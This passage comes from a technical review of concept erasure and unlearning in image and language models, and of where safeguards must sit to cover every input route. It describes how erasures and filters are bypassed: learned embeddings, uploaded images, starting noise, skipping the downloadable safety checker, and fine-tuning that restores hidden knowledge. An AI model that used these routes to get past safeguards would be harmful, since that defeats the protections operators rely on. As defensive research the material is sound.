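A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of churches, rather than only block the text that leads to it, can either train the denoiser to get churches wrong or train a new model on a dataset with no churches in it. Both methods go further than a text-side edit, but they also affect much more than churches.

### Raising the error on the concept

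Ordinary training reduces the denoiser's error on noisy pictures. Gradient ascent reverses this for pictures of the concept. If $L_f$ is the usual squared error on those pictures, each step moves the weights in the direction that increases it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is now the step size. Lu and colleagues had the original model generate 500 pictures of each concept and used them for 60 steps of ascent, or only 10 for English springers and garbage trucks. They kept the runs short because longer ones damage the rest of the model. A squared error has no upper limit, so ascent never finishes by itself, and someone has to decide when to stop.

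The damage to other concepts follows from a short calculation. If $L_r$ is the error on some other kind of picture, such as castles, one step changes it by about

$$L_r(\theta + \eta\nabla L_f) - L_r(\theta) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_r \cdot \nabla L_f.$$

Removing churches also makes the model worse at drawing castles whenever the gradients for the two concepts point in similar directions. They usually will, because the weights that help with a church's stone walls also help with a castle's. Some weights help with edges and shading in every picture, so even pictures of golf balls may get worse.

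*UNO* (2025) describes a small model of handwritten digits that forgot every digit, not just the targeted 1, after 49 steps of gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used gradient ascent to remove airplanes from a small image model, which badly degraded its pictures of other classes. They also retrained the model from scratch without airplanes. The retrained model produced unrelated images when prompted for an airplane but still produced good images of the other classes.

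Ascent can also overshoot. A model that had never seen a church would still predict the noise over a half-visible one fairly well, because it knows other buildings. Ascent pushes the error higher than that model's. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) studied this problem in simple classifiers, where the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically related. Alternating ascent on the data to forget with ordinary training on the data to keep could leave a classifier further from one retrained on only the data to keep than it was before the unlearning.

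### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector comes from teaching the model more about the concept. The developer fine-tunes a copy on pictures of churches, records how every weight changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\tau.$$

After one step of plain gradient descent, the task vector is $\tau = -\eta\nabla L_f$, so subtracting it is the same as taking one step of gradient ascent. The methods diverge over longer runs because ascent recalculates its direction at weights it has already damaged, whereas a task vector is computed entirely on a model that still works. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps and subtracted 1.75 times the resulting change in weights.

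Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, used task vectors to remove concepts because this method need not depend on any prompt. They tested it on a model that draws digits, whose "prompts" were lists of eight numbers, few enough to search systematically on a grid. They retrained one copy to draw other digits when prompted for a zero, but some other inputs still produced zeros with high probability. In the copy edited with a task vector, even the best input they found was less likely to produce a zero.

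No one can search Stable Diffusion's inputs that way, so choosing the edit strength $\alpha$ is difficult. If it is too small, the concept remains, and if it is too large, the whole model gets worse. Pham and colleagues collect many different learned embeddings for the concept and use them to choose both $\alpha$ and which weights to edit.

### Choosing which weights to move

SalUn limits the damage by leaving half of the weights alone. It first calculates the gradient of the error on pictures of the concept, without changing anything. A weight with a large gradient has a strong effect on those pictures, and SalUn marks it as "salient":

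$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \left|\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial \theta_i}\right| \ge \gamma, \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the weights can move. They then train those weights to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right] + \beta L_r.$$

The first term makes the model's prediction for the concept $c$ match its prediction for another concept $c'$, so that the prompt "church" might produce an image of a golf ball. The second term trains the model as usual on everything it should keep.

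In tests of SalUn on ten objects, a classifier failed to find the erased object in 99.82% of pictures on average. In the small model, choosing at random which half of the weights to change gave visibly worse pictures. But a weight that matters for churches may matter just as much for castles, and the mask doesn't exclude such shared weights. The first term of the training loss also still targets the model's response to the concept's name. SalUn therefore shares an aim with text-side edits, even though it changes weights deep in the denoiser. This may be why golf balls often returned after the harmless training in *The Illusion of Unlearning*.

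### The cost to other concepts

Lu and colleagues measured side effects by prompting each erased model for the study's other 12 concepts. The unedited model's rate on the study's concepts was 78.0%.

| Method | Other concepts recognised | Erased concept recognised with a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| RECE | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| ESD-x | 71.3% | 65.9% |
| ESD-u | 70.4% | 31.8% |
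| Task vectors | 60.4% | 6.2% |
| STEREO | 52.8% | 6.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% | 0.6% |

Gradient ascent removed about a third of the model's ability to draw things other than the chosen concept. That damage doesn't explain the last column, because if the model's ability to draw churches had fallen by the same proportion, it should still have produced them about half the time. So gradient ascent does seem to affect the chosen concept much more than others.

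Methods also differ in how much damage they do for the resistance they provide. Learned embeddings succeeded half as often against ESD-u as against ESD-x, and the difference in damage was within the margin of error. Task vectors and STEREO resisted embeddings equally well, and task vectors did less harm. But an outside classifier recovered concepts far more often from task-vector models than from STEREO models, and the ranking reversed when the original model had drawn the first 10 steps. The choice between task vectors and STEREO therefore depends on which inputs users will have.

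Most of the 12 concepts had little in common with the erased one. Erasure usually does more damage to closely related concepts, even with methods that edit only the text side. After Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) erased objects with UCE in *EMMA*, the model still drew 93.4% of randomly chosen objects but only 86.0% of similar ones, compared with about 94% of each before. When they erased art styles, the model's success rate at drawing similar styles fell from 68.7% to 58.1% with MACE, 30.2% with UCE and 20.0% with ESD.

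### Aiming at a model that never learned the concept

Several methods from 2026 claim a better balance. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, argue that earlier methods go wrong because they specify what to suppress without specifying what the model should draw instead. Their ideal is a model trained from scratch without the concept. They approximate it by looking for the smallest change to the original distribution that makes the concept rare, which gives

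$$p^*(x \mid y) \propto p(x \mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

for each prompt $y$. The penalty $E(x)$ is zero for ordinary pictures and rises with the strength of the concept in the picture.

Suppose the prompt "a famous painting" produces a Van Gogh 10% of the time, a Monet 30% and something else 60%, and the penalty makes each Van Gogh a hundred times less likely. After rescaling to total 100%, Van Gogh has 0.1%, Monet 33.3% and the rest 66.6%, so Monet is still half as common as the rest. By contrast, a method that only rewarded the absence of Van Gogh could produce the same harmless picture every time.

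To train towards this target, TILDE estimates the finished picture at each denoising step and scores it with CLIP. It penalizes only scores above a threshold, which trains a LoRA adapter to steer the model away from the concept. In a test on Pikachu, the model kept 76% of related concepts with the threshold and 8% without it.

The table shows some of George and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, as judged by a vision-language model. "Erased" is the share of pictures without the concept, and the other columns show how often Stable Diffusion drew what it should have kept. The DUO method trains on preferences between pictures.

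| Method | Objects: erased | Related kept | General kept | Styles: erased | Related kept | General kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 83% | 29% | 93% | 87% |
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 79% | 55% | 81% | 84% |
| DUO | 91% | 76% | 88% | 56% | 49% | 87% |
| MACE | 44% | 79% | 83% | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 86% | 88% | 76% | 84% |

TILDE erases more than UCE. It also preserves more than most methods that erase equally well, though DUO comes close on objects. MACE's 1% looks more like a failed run than a fair result, because MACE preserved styles well in Wei and colleagues' tests.

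There is less evidence that TILDE comes close to a model that never learned the concept. George and colleagues measured the distance with FADE, a score from *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) that compares the likelihoods two models assign to each other's pictures. A lower score means the models are closer. TILDE scored 130 on styles, only slightly better than UCE's 138, even though UCE mostly failed to erase them. The reference model was Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned without the style, rather than a model trained from scratch, so it had probably already learned Van Gogh. Because these tests used prompts, they can't show whether the concept also became rarer under the null prompt.

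*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), from October, reports the best trade-off in its own comparison for celebrities, art styles and characters, but its method only matches DUO on nudity.

### Training without the concept

The surest way to keep a concept out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. In an early large-scale attempt, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 excluded pictures from its web collection that an automatic classifier had scored high for explicit content. Gandikota and colleagues found that explicit output on one set of prompts fell by about half.

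Wei and colleagues later compared versions 1.4 and 2.1 on seven kinds of unsafe content, including some related to violence, which the filter was not designed for. When a prompt named the content, it appeared in 52.9% of version 1.4's pictures and 33.8% of version 2.1's. With long descriptions that avoided the name, the figures were 39.4% and 43.9%, so the newer model had no advantage. The versions also differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so the filter may not account for all of these results.

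Developers of recent image models filter their training data heavily, mainly, they say, to improve quality. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering for quality, variety and the match between pictures and captions. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started with about 10 billion captioned pictures and kept 1.3 billion, then added pictures of rare concepts to fill the gaps. Adding rare concepts is close to the opposite of erasure, and developers have a commercial reason to do it, since a general-purpose model sells better if it can draw everything.

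Filters can also remove more than intended. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of an extra filter with simple rules, such as excluding very bright, very dark and very elongated pictures. The model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, perhaps because pages of text are often bright, and the developers dropped the filter.

Filtering a concept out of training data removes only the images that a detector finds. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children, so that developers could leave them out of training data. The best method found 94% of them. If a church detector did equally well on a collection with 20 million pictures of churches, it would miss 1.2 million, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

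Even if a filter removes every picture of a cat playing the violin, a model that has seen cats and violins separately can probably still draw one. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove all cats or all violins from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data with a harmless combination of concepts. The models could still produce it, and needed only a few more attempts than models trained on unfiltered data.

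One way to measure protection is to count the attempts a user needs to get a picture of the concept. If each picture has probability $r$ of showing the concept, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-r)^n$. If a filter lowers $r$ from 50% to 1%, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success rises from 4 to 230. That is a large improvement, but a computer could still generate 230 pictures in perhaps an hour.

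Removing a much broader category can work better. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained without pictures of people, whose developers could not get it to draw any person. But few customers would want a general image model that can't draw people. Narrower filters have side effects too. Removing pictures of children from the training data also made Creţu and colleagues' models worse at drawing playgrounds.

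### Why a filtered model can still learn the concept

A filter that removes every example of the concept from the training data meets the retraining standard by definition, provided it is applied to the data for every part of the model. Developers often train only the denoiser from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder, which may have learned from pictures of the concept. If the filter misses some examples, the model trains on fewer pictures of the concept but could still learn to draw it.

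Filtering the training data often helps a model meet the prompt standard but doesn't guarantee it, because the model may build the concept from others it has learned. The fixed-weights standard is even harder to meet, since a model that has learned towers, windows and stone might produce a church if the input is detailed enough.

A completely filtered model also meets the relearning standard, because the standard compares other models against one that never saw the concept. But the concept can still be easy to teach. Creţu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a model to draw a cartoon character it had never seen, and *Opt-In Art* found the same for painters' styles. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives no protection once people can download and train the model. They argue that a protected model should take about as much effort to adapt as a new one takes to train from scratch.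 This requirement is far stricter than the relearning standard, and neither filtering nor erasure comes close to meeting it.

### Where a concept ends

Every method in this section requires deciding what belongs to the concept. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase the related style of Edvard Munch. They wonder whether removing Van Gogh might affect Munch, while removing Munch would leave Van Gogh intact. They don't think any current method allows that kind of control.

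To build a test for *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) had to decide which related concepts should disappear along with the erased one. After erasing "cat", they expected "kitten" and "tabby" to disappear and "tiger" and "cheetah" to stay. After erasing Van Gogh, they expected Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard to stay. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each kind of concept.

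| Model | Other names for the erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| MACE | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE preserved tigers but left most kittens intact. Receler removed most kittens, but it also removed two thirds of similar artists. AdvUnlearn harmed tigers about as much as Receler did, even though it usually edits only the text encoder. Leaving the denoiser unedited therefore doesn't protect related concepts. The breadth of inputs a method suppresses seems to matter more.

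Erasing a broad word can instead leave narrower concepts intact. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models that no longer responded to "electronic" still drew laptops. Erasure can also damage unrelated concepts. In tests for *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the model got worse at drawing bell cotes and oboes whichever concept the team erased, apparently because it had never drawn them very well.

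Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, attribute much of the harm to features that the erased concept shares with similar concepts. Their method, CARE, works on the text side, changing the cross-attention values during sampling. It removes less of what the erased concept shares with a list of concepts to keep. When they erased Snoopy, CARE changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less than the earlier method it builds on did, and it also made Snoopy slightly less recognisable.

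A two-number example shows what this leaves behind. The first number stands for "cartoon" and the second for "Snoopy", so Snoopy's vector is $(1, 1)$ and another cartoon, which should be kept, is $(1, 0)$. Removing everything along $(1, 1)$ erases Snoopy completely but turns the other cartoon into $(0.5, -0.5)$. With a moderate setting, CARE instead removes the part along $(1, 3)$. The other cartoon becomes $(0.9, -0.3)$, which is much closer to the original, but Snoopy becomes $(0.6, -0.2)$ and keeps more than half of his "cartoon" component.

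The more carefully an erasure method protects neighbouring concepts, the more shared features it leaves for rebuilding the erased one. Leaving those features is probably what the owner of a cartoon dog wants. But the features a church shares with neighbouring concepts include walls, towers, arches and stained glass, which make up most of a church.

The right boundary depends on why someone wants the concept removed. A living illustrator may want protection from imitations that never use their name, and losing a few similar styles could then be acceptable. Van Gogh influenced many later painters, and a museum that used the model for teaching would want it to keep Munch's style. The retraining standard doesn't fully settle the boundary. Munch's own paintings would stay in the training data, but someone still has to decide whether to remove student copies of *Starry Night*, posters inspired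 by it and photographs of the gallery where it hangs.

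## Blocking topics at the prompt of a language model

Language models are good for testing whether blocking a topic at the prompt removes the model's knowledge of it, because knowledge of a fact is easier to check than knowledge of an art style. A model either gives a person's date of birth or it doesn't, and researchers can invent the person so that nothing else in the training data reveals the answer. Text is also a language model's main input, and the model turns every token into an embedding before doing anything else, so a gate at the embeddings acts before the rest of the network.

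### Corrupting the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, built such a gate, which they call ECO. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, estimates the probability $p$ that a prompt concerns the forgotten topic. If $p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the program corrupts the prompt's embeddings $e$ before the main model receives them:

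$$\text{input} = \begin{cases} \text{Corrupt}(e;\sigma) & \text{if } p \ge \tau, \\ e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The corruption can be random noise added to just the first number of each token's embedding, with $\sigma$ setting the noise's strength. The main model's weights never change. CE-SDWV intervenes at a similar point in an image model, between the text encoder and the denoiser.

Refusing to answer would be simpler. But a model that had never seen the topic would try to answer and get it wrong, and Liu and colleagues wanted to match that model's outputs, an aim known as "weak unlearning". They estimate how such a model would score on a test, which for questions with four options is 25%, the rate for guessing. Then they look for the $\sigma$ that brings the real model's score closest to the estimate. If $d(\sigma)$ is the remaining gap, each update compares a slightly stronger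 corruption with a slightly weaker one:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k + \mu) - d(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}.$$

This needs only the model's outputs, so nobody has to compute gradients through a network with hundreds of billions of weights.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, which should stay high. RMU is an unlearning method that trains the model to produce disturbed activations on dangerous text.

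| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 63.2% | 43.6% | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |

ECO's scores look like those of a model that knows nothing about weapons but has kept its other knowledge. Both results follow largely from the design. The team tuned $\sigma$ to make the model guess on flagged questions, and unflagged questions go to the original model, so the last column measures how often the classifier wrongly flags a question. More surprisingly, a $\sigma$ tuned for Zephyr on 100 synthetic questions also worked on much larger models, including one with 236 billion parameters.

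The gate was also precise when the task was to forget law but keep jurisprudence. ECO left the jurisprudence score unchanged at 74.1%, while RMU cut it to 37.0%.

### Passing the benchmarks with a keyword search

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried even simpler gates on three standard benchmarks. For the first, they began every prompt with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the Harry Potter books. Requests of this kind mostly had no effect on image models, but this instruction halved the familiarity Llama 2 7B showed with the books, and it worked better on larger models. It also lowered the 7B model's score on a common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%.

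The second benchmark, TOFU, uses 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. A model first learns them all and must then forget some of the authors. The instruction had no effect, but a keyword search for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about them and let every other question through. The search worked because nearly every question names exactly one author.

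For WMDP, the filter was another language model, which judged whether a question would suit a general college exam. When it judged a question unsuitable, the main model was told to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on biology fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, a much smaller drop than with RMU. On chemistry the filter did better than RMU, leaving accuracy at 35.3% rather than 45.8%. The filter had never seen the material to be forgotten, and seems to have relied on WMDP's questions being harder than those the main model should still answer.

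If a keyword filter can pass a benchmark, passing it doesn't show that a method has changed what a model knows. These benchmarks score outputs, so they apply the language-model version of the prompt standard. One of TOFU's measures stops working under the keyword filter because it divides by the probability of the correct answer, which the filter often makes zero. Thaker and colleagues recommend metrics that examine the weights directly if researchers want to reward methods for changing the weights.

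### When matching behaviour is enough

Thaker and colleagues also make a good case for filters. If a company has already published a model's weights, nobody can take back the private data in them, even if the company changes later versions. Unlearning for privacy therefore matters mostly when outsiders have never had the weights and can only send prompts. They then see only the model's outputs, which a filter can control as well as retraining can. A filter may also be much quicker to set up, which helps when a company discovers a leak and has to act the same day.

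Recent evidence supports this defence in a harder setting. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leak personal details of invented people when working as agents, which can call tools and search documents before they answer. The team counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool use, answer or later summary. They compared ECO with 20 published methods, most of which edit the weights, on details that the models had learned in training. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards forgetting the right people, remembering the others and keeping the agent working.

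| Model | Best of the 20 methods | ECO | Model that never saw the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.726 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.920 | 0.927 |

ECO received no score on a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the agent failed on about half of the tasks even with no intervention.

How much an agent leaks depends heavily on where the block is applied. In another test on Mistral, the agent could search a database containing secrets. A filter on the agent's reasoning reduced leaks in the final answer from 79.7% to 65.5% of queries, but the search results still contained the secrets, and the total leak rate stayed at about 83%. ECO garbled the person's name before the agent could look it up, and nothing leaked.

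ECO had an advantage in these tests that it wouldn't have in practice, because Yu and colleagues gave its gate the exact set of people to forget. A real classifier would miss some prompts and flag others by mistake. Thaker and colleagues likewise assumed that users would ask ordinary questions and not try to get around the filter.

### Running the model without the wrapper

Someone who has the weights can run the model without ECO's classifier. This takes less effort than most ways around an edited image model, because it requires no learned embedding or retraining. Liu and colleagues exclude such people from their threat model, and Yu and colleagues point out that the secret stays in the weights.

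Methods that edit the weights would have the advantage here if they removed the secrets, but Yu and colleagues found that none of the 20 demonstrably did. They examined five ways of editing Llama's weights more closely. After three of these, the model remained usable and still picked the correct detail from four options 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained without the secrets. After the other two, it picked correctly about 60% of the time but was nearly useless for anything else.

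The comparison with a model that never saw the secrets is a negative control, which most image tests lack. Such a control is much easier to arrange for invented birthdays than for churches.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed a fact or taught it again. They had a model unlearn a large set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't imply one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. A model can't work out when a bridge opened from the year a treaty was signed, so if it can give the bridge's date after retraining on the treaty's, the bridge's date was probably still in the weights.

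Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the final weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, if the bridge had opened in a different year.

For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the untouched fifth reached at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods in the main tests, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. The 88% figure is far above what guessing could explain. A model guessing among four options would score 25%, which is 33% of the original model's accuracy if the original scored 75%.

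Deeb and Roger also ran a control with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on the other birthdays, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about the ones being tested. When a model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, two of the three unlearning methods kept accuracy after retraining below 35%, close to guessing, so those methods may have removed the birthdays. Tests such as TOFU, which teach a model new facts and then erase them, could therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge the model learned earlier.

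The test can't prove that a fact is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, and retraining on some would not uncover the others. It also needs a topic that divides into independent facts, which rules out skills such as programming. Image concepts are hard to test for the same reason, but a version for art might work. A team could erase 100 painters from a model at once, retrain it on pictures by 80 of them and ask it for pictures in the style of the other 20. Painters influence each other, so the test would also need a control model trained without art.

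Later work mostly agrees that unlearning hides much knowledge rather than erasing it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts restored some of those facts in most of the unlearned models. Ships similarly returned to an image model after training on trout and roses. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that looked best before retraining tended to worsen the most after it. Gradient ascent had badly damaged Zephyr, reducing its general accuracy to 26.3%, but retraining raised it to 54.5% and restored some of the forgotten knowledge. This is a reason for caution about gradient ascent in image models, where it also caused large general damage.

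How much knowledge retraining recovers still depends heavily on the data used. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining on the forgotten examples themselves recovered far more than retraining on indirect substitutes. Three of the five optimisers it tried produced no working attack, so a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps on the secret, but not after 50 steps of training that didn't include it. The paper treats the fast return as proof that the secret was never removed, although the training itself supplied the secret.

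### Leaving the topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning with never teaching the topic. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents without visibly reducing the models' unrelated abilities.

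The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology.

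This barrier is modest in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000.

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, much as an image model can copy features from a reference picture. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

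Filtering training data seems to keep facts out of a model more effectively than visual concepts, which an image model can often assemble from other things it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxic language.

Filtering training data also works better with larger models and when it removes smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This slowed their largest models' progress on medical text by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

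The newest approach adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on medical text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model trained only on filtered text. This more than meets the relearning standard, because the model was harder to teach than one never trained on the topic. As with meta-unlearning in image models, needing more fine-tuning doesn't mean that the model contains less medical knowledge.

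## What complete mediation would require

A developer who can't remove a model's knowledge of churches may still be able to stop people from using that knowledge. ECO did this well for language models, as long as every prompt passed through its classifier. In the 1970s, when people with different levels of clearance began to share computers, security engineers worked out what such a guard needs.

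Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), state the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. The paper's first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, also recommends listing what to permit rather than what to refuse. A mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of refusals may go unnoticed because it lets someone in.

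Text-side erasure blocks specific inputs and allows all others. An edit to "church", for example, doesn't block inputs that the developer didn't think of. Plain prompts rarely reveal these gaps, because people using a system don't normally look for ways around its checks.

Three years earlier, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described a "reference monitor" for the US Air Force. This mechanism compares each program's request for data with a list of what its user may do. Anderson made three demands of it:

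1. The system must always invoke it.
2. Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The US standards agency NIST still makes the same demands, in a security control that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The check therefore failed the first requirement. Treating the operating system as part of the check didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

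Erasure methods involve a similar trade-off. UCE's edit is small enough to analyse with algebra, but reference images and starting noise can bypass it. Gradient ascent affects many more of the routes to a concept, but it changes hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can verify the effect of those changes on every input.

### The model as a graph

A graph of the model shows where a check would have to go. The text path is a single chain:

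$$\text{prompt} \to \text{text encoder} \to \text{text vectors} \to \text{denoiser} \to \text{decoder} \to \text{picture}.$$

A learned embedding enters the pipeline partway through. Starting noise, an uploaded picture and overwritten activations can all enter at the denoiser, bypassing the text encoder. New weights replace parts of the pipeline.

A set of points is a cut, in the graph theory sense, if every path from an entry point to the picture passes through at least one of them. The starting noise can reach the picture through the denoiser without passing through the text encoder or the text matrices, so these do not form a cut. Inversion with an empty prompt uses that path.

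Everything the model draws passes through the denoiser. The only path around it runs from the image encoder straight to the decoder and just returns the uploaded picture. But the denoiser has no separate step for filtering out churches, so it blocks them only if it has lost the knowledge needed to draw them. A text-side edit leaves most of that knowledge in place.

Every path through the model ends at the finished picture, so a detector there can catch a church whether it came from a prompt, an upload or a customer's adapter. It also avoids the dispute over whether the model's knowledge of churches was recovered or supplied, since the operator only needs to know what the picture shows. However, someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the detector, so checking the output covers every path only where the operator controls every run.

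The position of a check matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a text edit reduces a prompt's chance of producing a church to 2%, but an uploaded picture still succeeds 90% of the time. A user who knows both routes will choose the upload, so the edit gives no protection against that user. Adding a detector that misses 5% of churches in finished pictures would reduce the upload's success rate to $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$ and the prompt's to 0.1%.

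Even then, if the detector's misses were independent, 50 upload attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The operator would usually see dozens of blocked pictures from one account before one got through, and could suspend the account.

### The check that each route needs

The operator of a model can switch off any of the checks in this table. The last column describes who else can.

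| Route | Check it needs | Who else can remove the check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A filter on the words, or an edited text encoder | Anyone who can run the model without the filter or with another encoder |
| Learned embedding | A ban on uploaded vectors, or a trial run of each one | Anyone who can pass vectors to the denoiser |
| Reference image, starting image or mask | A detector on every upload | Anyone who can run the editing tool themselves |
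| Starting noise and sampler | Noise and sampling code that users can't change | Anyone who can change the sampling code |
| Activations | No outside access to the running program | Anyone who runs the program |
| Adapters and fine-tuning | Tests of the customised model as well as its training pictures | Anyone who can load or train weights |
| Finished picture | A detector on every output | Anyone who can decode a latent themselves |

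Scanning customers' training pictures for an erased concept can miss fine-tuning that restores it. Suriyakumar and colleagues used pictures of other things, such as trout and roses, to fine-tune a model from which ships had been erased, and the model could generate ships again. Testing the customised model would catch this if the test included ships. Keeping the output detector attached to every customised model is safer, because it doesn't require anyone to guess which concept might return.

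### When people can download the weights

Stable Diffusion's public release came with a safety checker, a separate program that examines finished pictures. It compares each picture's CLIP vector with stored vectors for unwanted concepts, and replaces the picture with a black one if its vector is too close to any of them.

This check is in the best place because it applies to the output, whether the image came from a prompt, an upload or inverted noise. It fails because the user runs it and can skip it. ESD edits the weights, so the user can't skip its block in the same way, but it blocks the model's response to a concept's name, and many routes to the concept don't use the name.

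Edits to downloaded weights aren't tamper-proof, since users can retrain the model, load an unedited text encoder or delete a detachable eraser. Keeping the method secret wouldn't help for long. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* points out that secrecy isn't realistic for a system that many people have copies of.

According to the Anderson report, the computers of its time could support a secure query system, in which users could only send requests and read the answers, but could not be made secure if users could also write and run their own programs. This distinction fits image models well, because a website with a prompt box is a query system, while someone who downloads the weights can run any program on them.

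### When the operator runs the model

A hosted model can be a "protected subsystem" in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, meaning that outsiders can call it only at designated entry points and can't reach the data inside. The operator can then check prompts, uploaded pictures, editing instructions, fine-tuning requests and finished pictures. It needs no detector for starting noise or activations if users can't set them through the service.

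Hosted services don't necessarily use this advantage. The commercial image editors that Yang and colleagues tested reacted much more to the instruction than to the uploaded picture.

An output detector wastes the computation spent on pictures it blocks, and it will sometimes mistake a castle for a church. It may also block people who upload their own photographs of churches to have them brightened. A developer who only wants to stop the model from inventing churches would need to compare the upload with the result. The detector must also be able to recognise churches, so the operator still stores knowledge of the concept, though in a program that can't generate pictures.

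### One model behind several interfaces

An operator that controls every run may not check every run. In January 2026, people could use the image tools of xAI's chatbot Grok by tagging its account on the social network X, using a Grok tab on X, or using Grok's own website or app.

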